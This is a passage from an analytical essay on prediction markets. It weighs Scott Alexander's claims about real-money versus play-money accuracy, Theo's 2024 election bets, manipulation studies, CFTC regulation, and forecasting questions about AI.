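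He also thought real-money markets had a history of strange prices. Harris still had a 7% chance of being the next president on PredictIt days after she lost, and Trump had a 9% chance there long after the 2020 election. Fees, taxes and legal barriers keep people from correcting such errors. The weakness of forecasting for reputation is that most people have no reason to try. But Metaculus users don't have to choose between forecasting and investing, and Alexander put Manifold about halfway between real-money markets and reputation-based forecasting. He wrote that he hadn't originally expected these "soft" incentives to work as well as money, but the record had changed his mind.

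Alexander was also confident because he knew why the prices had separated. Until early October, Trump's chances were steadily about 4 points higher on Polymarket than on Metaculus. Then a French banker known as Theo began betting millions of dollars on Trump. Reporters estimated his total bet at between $30 million and $75 million, and Neyman estimated it at about $100 million. The gap with Metaculus reached 13 points at its widest. Alexander believed that the other real-money sites followed Polymarket because traders exploited price differences between the sites, and that without Theo, Trump's price would have been about 54%.

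Alexander argued that Theo might have pushed the price to 90% if he had been ten times richer, or to only 56% if he had bought a yacht first. Trump's real chances couldn't depend on how much money Theo had. This argument is persuasive about the six points between 54% and 60%. The other four points were there before Theo arrived, so calling them a mispricing depends on Metaculus's record alone.

Alexander discounted Polymarket's price because one large trader had moved it. The same reasoning counts against Manifold, because the 2022 scores he relied on include a Manifold price that one large trader had moved.

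### Could anyone have bet against Theo?

Alexander explained why thousands of people didn't show up to correct the price. An American who wanted to bet on Polymarket needed software to disguise their location, an account at a cryptocurrency exchange and a digital wallet. He imagined someone with $1 million who could manage all this. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, this person should bet a sixth of it, about $166,000, if Harris shares cost 40 cents and are worth 50. Almost nobody would dare to bet that much, and Alexander thought $2,000 was realistic. At that stake, it would take 15,000 to 35,000 such people to match Theo, and he didn't believe that many existed.

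His estimate assumes that other bettors would have to match Theo dollar for dollar, which overstates the money needed. When a Trump share costs 60 cents, the person on the other side pays only 40, so $20 million to $50 million would be enough. That is 10,000 to 25,000 people betting $2,000 each. The number of people needed also depends heavily on how much each one bets. If they bet what the Kelly formula recommends, 120 to 300 would be enough.

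Alexander's estimate leaves out people like Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger who could have bet a five- or six-figure sum against Trump without using cryptocurrency. Interactive Brokers, an ordinary brokerage, had begun offering election contracts. McCluskey didn't bet because he saw little reason to think Theo was more biased or foolish than the forecasters at 50%. In his view, the price reflected both Theo's opinion and the decisions of everyone who looked at Theo's bet and chose not to oppose it.

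McCluskey added that Interactive Brokers had reported $560 million in election contracts and Kalshi a little under $400 million, so there was enough money to offset most of Theo's effect if traders had seen good reason to. These volumes somewhat overstate the money available, because they count a dollar again each time someone trades it, while Theo bought and held. Polymarket's volume is even less trustworthy, since Fortune's *The false premise of prediction markets* (2024) reported that two research firms had found signs of traders faking activity there. McCluskey also thought that markets get more reliable as they grow, which would make the small markets of earlier years a poor guide to 2024.

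The disagreement is about why Kalshi and Betfair, a large betting exchange, had prices so close to Polymarket's. One of Alexander's commenters objected that arbitrage works in both directions. If Trump costs 55 cents on Kalshi and Harris costs 40 on Polymarket, a trader can buy both for 95 cents and collect a dollar, but those purchases lower Polymarket's Trump price as well as raising Kalshi's. Betfair alone had taken hundreds of millions of dollars, so the commenter questioned why all the other markets would have moved toward Theo's price. A former professional gambler answered that bookmakers don't build models for politics and just follow whichever market they think is well informed. McCluskey suggested measuring Theo's effect by the gap between Polymarket and the other real-money sites. That gap was small by the end, which would mean that Theo had distorted the price very little, unless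 arbitrage had already closed it.

The timing supports Alexander, since the usual 4-point gap with Metaculus widened when Theo started buying. But commenters mentioned that Harris also had a run of interviews that went badly in October, and that early-voting figures looked good for Republicans. Market prices could reflect both, while a model built on polls would miss them.

McCluskey also reported a comparison that avoids most of the differences between sites. By the autumn of 2024, Manifold ran some of its questions twice, once in mana and once in Sweepcash, a token that users could redeem for dollars. Trump's price was usually about 5 points higher in Sweepcash, which was about half of the gap between Manifold and Polymarket. McCluskey bet against Trump in Sweepcash at 55% while buying Trump with mana at prices up to 52%, mostly because the real-money markets were higher. The difference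 might mean that people think harder about money, or only that Sweepcash attracted traders who were copying Polymarket. The evidence is one trader's recollection of some small markets, which McCluskey began to notice only about a week before the vote and mostly found uninteresting.

Other forecasters took Alexander's side on particular points. Mary Pat Campbell, in *Polymarket Prediction Post-mortem*, thought Polymarket had done fairly well but agreed that the rules keep informed people out. She can't bet on any of these sites herself because of her job. Neyman, in *Seven lessons I didn't learn from election day* (2024), argued that Theo had just been lucky. Theo had paid for private polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote, on the theory that some Trump supporters won't admit they support him. Neyman objected that Democrats are packed into cities. Suppose a quarter of a state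 lives in a city that votes 80-20 for Harris and the rest lives in places that vote 60-40 for Trump. The state is tied, yet if people correctly report how most of their neighbours will vote, 75% will say Trump. Neyman also found that when a pollster asked a similar question about friends and family in 2022, Republicans led by 16 points, compared with 3 on the ordinary question.

Readers replied that people may answer a question about their neighbours by giving their own opinion, and that Theo could have corrected for geography using past results. Neyman doubted that the corrected poll would add anything to normal polls. If Neyman is right, Theo's bets carried little information, and McCluskey gave them too much weight.

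### What happened to "get rich quick"?

Two years earlier, Alexander's FAQ had been much more confident that other traders would correct prices distorted by rich ones. If somebody spent $100 million to make global warming look unlikely, he argued, everyone else would be offered a hundredfold return. He expected the news to reach the front page of Reddit, and Goldman Sachs to join in if nobody else did. If a company bid Trump's chances up from 50% to 90% to protect itself against tariffs, he wrote, "you can get rich quick by bidding it back down."

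His evidence was his own bet on the felony-charge market, which Manifold's users reversed within the hour. A commenter under *PSA Predictions markets often have very low liquidity* quoted a fuller account, in which Alexander valued the mana he spent at about $2. He admitted that his bet wasn't a great test, because a real manipulator might be subtler and move the price by only a few points.

A similar case involved real money. According to Naked Capitalism's *A failed attempt at market manipulation* (2024), somebody put about $2.5 million into election markets that September, hoping to move prices long enough to make around $130,000 on a related bet. The attempt failed and cost them a few thousand dollars.

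Theo's bet differs from both in size and in how long he kept buying. More importantly, it wasn't obviously wrong. With the felony market at 95%, a share in "no charge" cost about 5 cents and was almost certain to pay a dollar. With Trump at 60%, a person who was sure that the true chance was 50% could pay 40 cents for a share worth 50, but would lose all 40 cents half the time. The FAQ's example began "Suppose that everyone knows Trump has a 50-50 chance", but in 2024 nobody knew that. After the election, Alexander accepted that the correcting mechanism assumes traders have roughly comparable amounts of money, and said he had never heard of a hedge fund betting on a prediction market. He expected more small traders to be there to bet against the next whale.

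Alexander told one commenter that it was "just inherently harder" for a man with $75 million to ruin a play-money market. That is probably true, though the commenter pointed out that $75 million would buy a lot of fake accounts. But Manifold's prices aren't necessarily hard to move. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* describes how little it cost in 2024 to shift Manifold's markets on how various candidates would do if nominated. The essay also mentions a busy Manifold market on whether Trump would be president on 1 January 2026, which stood 10 points above the site's markets on whether he would win the election. That gap is as large as the one between Manifold and Polymarket that started the argument.

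The best evidence on small pushes comes from an experiment in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). The researchers took 817 Manifold markets and randomly bet each one up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5, or left it alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60. Other traders undid part of each push, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after two months. Pushes faded more in markets with more traders and in those where another site gave a probability for the same event. The presidential market had many traders and forecasts on other sites, so it should have been among the hardest to move.

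Rasooly and Rozzi then repeated the experiment on Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, and got broadly similar results. They suggest that the effects of their bets may have lasted because a 5-point change is small enough for the new price to look plausible. A trader may take a plausible price as a sign that somebody knows something and leave it alone, as McCluskey did with Theo's.

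## Would large, legal real-money markets be more accurate, including on AI?

Alexander's case is about real-money markets big enough to be worth a professional's time. He never thought that PredictIt, or Polymarket as it was in 2022, showed how accurate such markets could be, and at the time he thought US law was the main obstacle to them. Regulators have since eased restrictions, and monthly trading has grown from millions of dollars to billions.

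### Accurate, or a way to get rich

In the FAQ on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that either a prediction market is, over the long run, at least as accurate as the best public source, or somebody can get rich by betting according to that source's forecasts. If Nate Silver were consistently better than the market, people would bet according to his numbers until the price matched them. The same goes for a team of superforecasters or a rival market, as long as its forecasts are public.

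Bettors would first have to learn that Silver was better, which can take a long time. Alexander thought that in 2024 people could buy shares worth 50 cents for 40 by betting against Trump. At that price, they would need about 100 independent bets before their average profit stood two standard errors above zero. Presidential elections come every four years, so a market could misprice them by ten points for a lifetime without the results proving it.

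Alexander's exceptions are cases where traders would earn too little by correcting an error. For example, traders on Futuur, a small cryptocurrency site closed to Americans, put the chance of humans reaching Mars by 2024 at 25%. Alexander was sure humans wouldn't get there, but the market held only about $100. To make $33, he would have had to evade the ban, figure out how to use cryptocurrency and tie up $100 for a year.

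Alexander thought PredictIt leaned slightly conservative because many people who bet on Hillary Clinton in 2016 lost their money and left. He made a few hundred dollars from this bias every election year. Removing it would have taken about $85,000, or a hundred people betting the $850 maximum. The cap also helps explain why PredictIt had Trump at 9% after the 2020 election. According to *Mantic Monday 1/29/24*, those shares were on a landslide too big for Trump to have won even if all his fraud claims had succeeded. Someone who put $850 on "no" at 91 cents would have made about $84 before fees, which is too little for a firm like Goldman Sachs to hire statisticians to pursue.

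Fees, better returns in the stock market and distrust of the site also keep traders from correcting small pricing errors. Alexander gives the example of a 10% profit on a site with a 15% chance of going bust or cheating. He puts the expected loss at 5%, but it is 6.5%, since 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935.

### The regulators

Alexander blamed regulation for much of this. In January 2024 he excused the poor record of real-money markets by comparing them to solar power in 1990, which was also worse than the alternatives. The markets were a young technology, and he thought people knew what would help them grow. Many things that were worse than the alternatives in 1990 still are, so the comparison is convincing only if the argument in the FAQ is.

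In May 2024, however, the CFTC proposed to treat elections and award ceremonies as a kind of gaming and prohibit contracts on them by default. It already favoured contracts on economic events such as interest rates, disfavoured those on atrocities or gaming, and judged everything else case by case. One motive for the proposal was workload, since exchanges had listed about five event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, then 131 in 2021. In *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), Alexander compared this to banning surgery because malpractice lawyers want to go home early on Fridays. He pointed out that Britain allows election betting without the harms the CFTC feared. He also argued that defence contractors and oil companies already stand to gain or lose billions from elections, so people with a few thousand dollars on Kalshi were unlikely to be the ones who rigged them. He expected Kalshi to suffer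 most, but by that autumn it was offering contracts on the presidential election.

Manifold was trying to get round the law at the same time. Its growth and revenue had been unimpressive, and it copied the "sweepstakes" model of sites such as Chumba Casino. Customers pay for play money, receive sweepstakes tokens as a bonus, bet them and redeem the winnings for dollars. To keep up the pretence that the tokens are free, these casinos must also send them to people who ask by post. Alexander worked out that someone could make about $1,000 by handwriting 250 postcards to Chumba. Manifold called its token Sweepcash. Because real money was involved, the company also stopped creators from cancelling markets. Austin Chen left around then, saying that the site seemed "trapped in local optima", though he didn't explicitly blame the change.

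The sweepstakes did not last. By January 2026, Manifold was telling Alexander it wouldn't offer real money because Polymarket and Kalshi already dominated that business. Mana can again be converted only into donations, according to *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026), which uses Manifold data from April.

### Billions, mostly on sport

In January 2026, Alexander wrote in "The Monkey's Paw Curls", a *Mantic Monday* post on Astral Codex Ten, that he had got the big legal markets he wanted, but people were mostly using them to gamble. Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and one Polymarket question, on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week, had drawn $686,000. "Insofar as my advocacy helped make this possible, I am bad," he wrote. He attributed Polymarket's smaller share of sports betting to US regulators, who didn't mind bets on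 sport but disliked bets on wars, which Polymarket could offer from offshore.

He still trusted the prices. Polymarket gave a 20% chance that Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month, and several thousand people had put $6 million into the question. He thought 20% was probably the best estimate anyone could make, but he was disappointed that it made so little difference. He had predicted that markets like this would revolutionise society, and now he wrote, "I don't feel revolutionized." News reports on the Iranian protests didn't mention the market, and many of the questions he most wanted answered weren't on either site.

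In March, Alexander quoted a harsher explanation from Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Somebody has to lose the money that good forecasters win. If the losers are people with bad opinions, a site has a reason to attract more of them.

The CFTC has changed sides since 2024. In June 2026 it proposed rules for judging whether a contract is in the public interest (PYMNTS, *CFTC Proposes New Rules For What's Allowed on Prediction Markets*, 2026). In October it proposed a rule stating that it alone regulates contracts on sport, politics and culture, which would prevent states from regulating them (Law360, *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). Some states are fighting for control. Washington's attorney general, for example, sued Kalshi in March, according to the newsletter Predict This (2026). Exchanges will also have to collect data on traders' identities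 from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

### Money for making surprises happen

Knowing who placed a bet may matter more as stakes grow. Shortly before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, somebody bet $32,000 that it would happen. A reader of Astral Codex Ten put the winnings at over $400,000. Nobody has shown that the bettor was an insider, but the reader worried about more than officials leaking decisions. Officials who can bet on their decisions also have a reason to do "the maximally surprising thing", because unlikely outcomes pay best. A winning share bought at 90 cents returns 11%, while the Maduro bet returned more than twelve times the stake.

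Another reader replied that traders would allow for this, which would shrink the payoff. The first reader agreed, but said it would do so only by moving the price away from what the official would have done without a bet. A third thought a sensible insider would rather make 5% or 10% repeatedly on dull decisions, without attracting attention.

Alexander thinks insider trading is bad for other traders but good for accuracy. His argument holds for leaked information but not for a case in his own post, a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Traders had correctly given this almost no chance. Hours before the deadline, the map that Polymarket used to settle the question changed to show the town in Russian hands. Polymarket paid out on "yes", the map's publisher disowned the change and dismissed a member of staff, and somebody probably made a six-figure sum. It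 is hard to imagine anyone risking a job like that for mana. Alexander argues that a few markets are bound to go wrong when Polymarket settles about a thousand a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand.

### Did accuracy follow the money?

The broadest check is Asterisk's *are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), whose author used to be chief technology officer of Metaculus and now runs a company that provides AI forecasters. It examines about 6,800 markets that might help somebody make a decision, drawn from Kalshi and Polymarket markets since January 2024 and some older Kalshi ones. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading tended to be more accurate. Among shorter ones, about three-quarters of the sample, the amount of trading had no significant relationship with accuracy. Across the whole sample, accuracy improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving.

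This undercuts the hope that a bigger site would be more accurate on every kind of question, but it doesn't refute the FAQ, because little of the new money went to these questions. Trading in useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and had fallen to about $466 million by early 2026. The article also blames high-volume markets that attract fans instead of experts, or that have only a few traders betting thousands of dollars each.

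Evidence from the 2024 election is mixed. Kalshi and Polymarket beat the poll-based models in the presidential race, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), and one of the two had the best score in each of seven swing states. But Trump won all seven, so whichever forecaster favoured him most would have scored best in each. Polymarket's average Brier score in Pennsylvania, 0.181, is what a forecaster would get by giving Trump a chance of about 57% every day. The better evidence for Alexander comes from Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days, drew little money and were less accurate.

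*Price as Focal Point* (2026), a Vanderbilt study of more than 2,500 markets by Clinton and Huang, found nearly the reverse of what the FAQ predicts. PredictIt, which has low volume and a history of capped stakes, was right 93% of the time, against 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. These percentages count how often the price was on the correct side, and the study covered every political market on each site, so a site with more foregone conclusions would score higher. A Kalshi spokesman told DL News that the method "completely misunderstands prediction markets".

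### Play money against real money

*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) summarises two earlier studies with conflicting results on whether real money makes forecasts more accurate. In one, play-money markets forecast sport about as well as real-money markets did. In the other, real money improved accuracy on other kinds of event.

For Manifold, the most direct evidence comes from *Calibration City*, by a programmer called wasabipesto, who later built Brier.fyi, a site that matches equivalent questions across platforms. With 931 markets matched in 2025, no platform was best at everything. Kalshi led by a few percent, and Metaculus was best on science. Manifold did badly enough that Chen, who had donated to the project, was "slightly peeved" at its rank.

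*Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p&lt;0.05?* describes a stricter test that a student, who posts on Manifold as brod, planned for an undergraduate thesis. The student would collect at least 150 pairs of Manifold and Polymarket questions with identical rules, then use a logarithmic rule to score each site's price from a week before the answer was known. If the sites were equally good, either would be as likely to score higher on any pair. The student would therefore flip the sign of each score difference at random, repeat this 10,000 times, and see how often chance alone gave Polymarket a lead as large as its actual one.

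In an early plot of about 100 pairs, some of the widest gaps came from Manifold markets that traders had forgotten about, including one on how many SpaceX Starship launches would reach space. The comparison was still unresolved in September 2025, when Manifold's traders gave Polymarket a 55% chance of a significant lead. One of them had simulated the test on the assumption that Polymarket was better and got a significant result only about half the time, so a failure to find a difference would be weak evidence that the two sites are equally accurate.

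The most favourable result for play money comes from Servan-Schreiber (2026), who sells play-money prediction markets. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, he analysed 1,141 markets on Hypermind, a play-money site that splits a few thousand euros a year among its best traders. Hypermind's average Brier score was 0.119, against 0.165 for Polymarket and 0.199 for Kalshi. When he reweighted the Polymarket and Kalshi scores to match Hypermind's mix of topics, they improved to 0.155 and 0.151.

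The reweighting alone put Kalshi ahead of Polymarket, which shows how much these scores depend on the questions. Hypermind's questions still differed from its rivals', often coming from different years, and Servan-Schreiber accepts that the comparison is "only suggestive". His evidence is weaker for his claim that Hypermind's prices are indistinguishable from perfectly calibrated ones while its rivals' errors are statistically significant. He had only 3,371 prices from Hypermind, compared with 347,373 from Kalshi, and a smaller sample makes real errors harder to detect.

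Even if Hypermind is as good as Polymarket, Manifold may not be. Hypermind gives everyone the same starting sum and no refills, so bad traders lose their influence permanently, whereas on Manifold they can buy more mana.

### Questions about AI

Many of the questions Alexander wants answered are about AI, and they are a poor fit for real-money markets. In the FAQ he asks what would count as "human-level AI". A system might beat people at most tasks but fail at a few, or impress in demonstrations while its makers refuse to let anybody test it. Metaculus writes long rules to settle such cases. One of its questions requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model Ferrari from instructions, and do well on set exams and programming problems. Manifold can instead name a judge and ask whether Scott Alexander will think an AI is human-level by 2050. Traders then have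 to allow for a foolish or dishonest judge, though Alexander thought they put the risk of dishonesty below 1% for well-known creators.

The cost of waiting is already a problem over two or three years, and it is far worse over decades. If stocks grow 4% a year, a dollar invested in 2022 becomes about $20 by 2100, so a bet that only doubles the dollar by then does much worse than stocks. Alexander suggested that a site could invest the stakes in index funds while traders wait, but he didn't expect this to work in practice. Questions about human extinction have a further problem, because anyone who correctly bet on extinction could not collect. For these questions he preferred tournaments, or asking people with good records on shorter-term questions.

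Forecasts without money have trouble with AI questions too. In January 2024, Metaculus users gave an 11% chance to a scenario called "Paperclipalypse", which Alexander took to require that AI wipe out humanity before 2050. On another question, they gave only a 1.5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. These estimates can't both be right, and Alexander guessed that different people had answered each question.

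Real-money traders would have had little incentive to fix this inconsistency. They could buy "no" on the first question for 89 cents and "yes" on the second for 1.5 cents, and at least one of the shares would have to pay a dollar. But the profit would be 9.5 cents after 26 years, or about 0.4% a year, and if only the extinction share paid, no one would be alive to collect.

The real-money sites mostly avoid such questions. A writer in Asterisk counted dozens of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $25 million traded, and judged them too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a law. Many are about which company will have the top model on a given date, and Kalshi has weekly versions. Both sites have relied on a leaderboard where the public votes for the answers it likes. When Alexander looked in January 2026, Polymarket had no such market for dates after the middle of the year,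 and its June market didn't list Google. He wanted to know whether scaling up current methods would lead to human-level AI, and whether that AI would be misaligned.

Manifold has far more questions, including some set years ahead, such as whether AI will generate a feature-length film by 2028. It is less clear how accurate its forecasts are. In *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a user scored 4,215 resolved markets tagged "AI", of which 32% resolved "yes". Forecasting 32% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.217. Manifold's prices three days after each market opened scored about 0.181, a modest improvement, and prices became much more accurate as resolution approached. The user later hid the post to redo the work, because it left out markets that closed quickly or never attracted three traders, and nobody could have known in advance which markets those would be.

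Alexander has found real-money markets informative on at least one AI question. In March 2026, after the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk", he looked at market estimates of the company's value in *Mantic Monday* on Astral Codex Ten. One market's estimate fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered within a day or two. On Polymarket, the probability of a valuation above $500 billion fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%. The prices more or less convinced him that the designation would barely hurt Anthropic, a possibility he wouldn't otherwise have considered.

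That question was about money and would be answered soon, and the FAQ's argument is strongest for questions of that kind. Stephen Grugett, one of Manifold's founders, has since started MNX, a real-money exchange for contracts on questions about AI, such as how high any model will score on a set of benchmarks by the end of the year. He told Alexander that its purpose was to let investors hedge against particular risks.

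For everything else, Alexander suggested in January that play money might be the better choice. People expect to be paid to research dull questions, but AI forecasters may soon do it for pennies. He proposed play-money markets for bots and expected their consensus to become as trustworthy as an ideal real-money market for humans, perhaps in 2027. But the bots would need to make different mistakes from one another, and bots built on the same few language models may well make the same ones.
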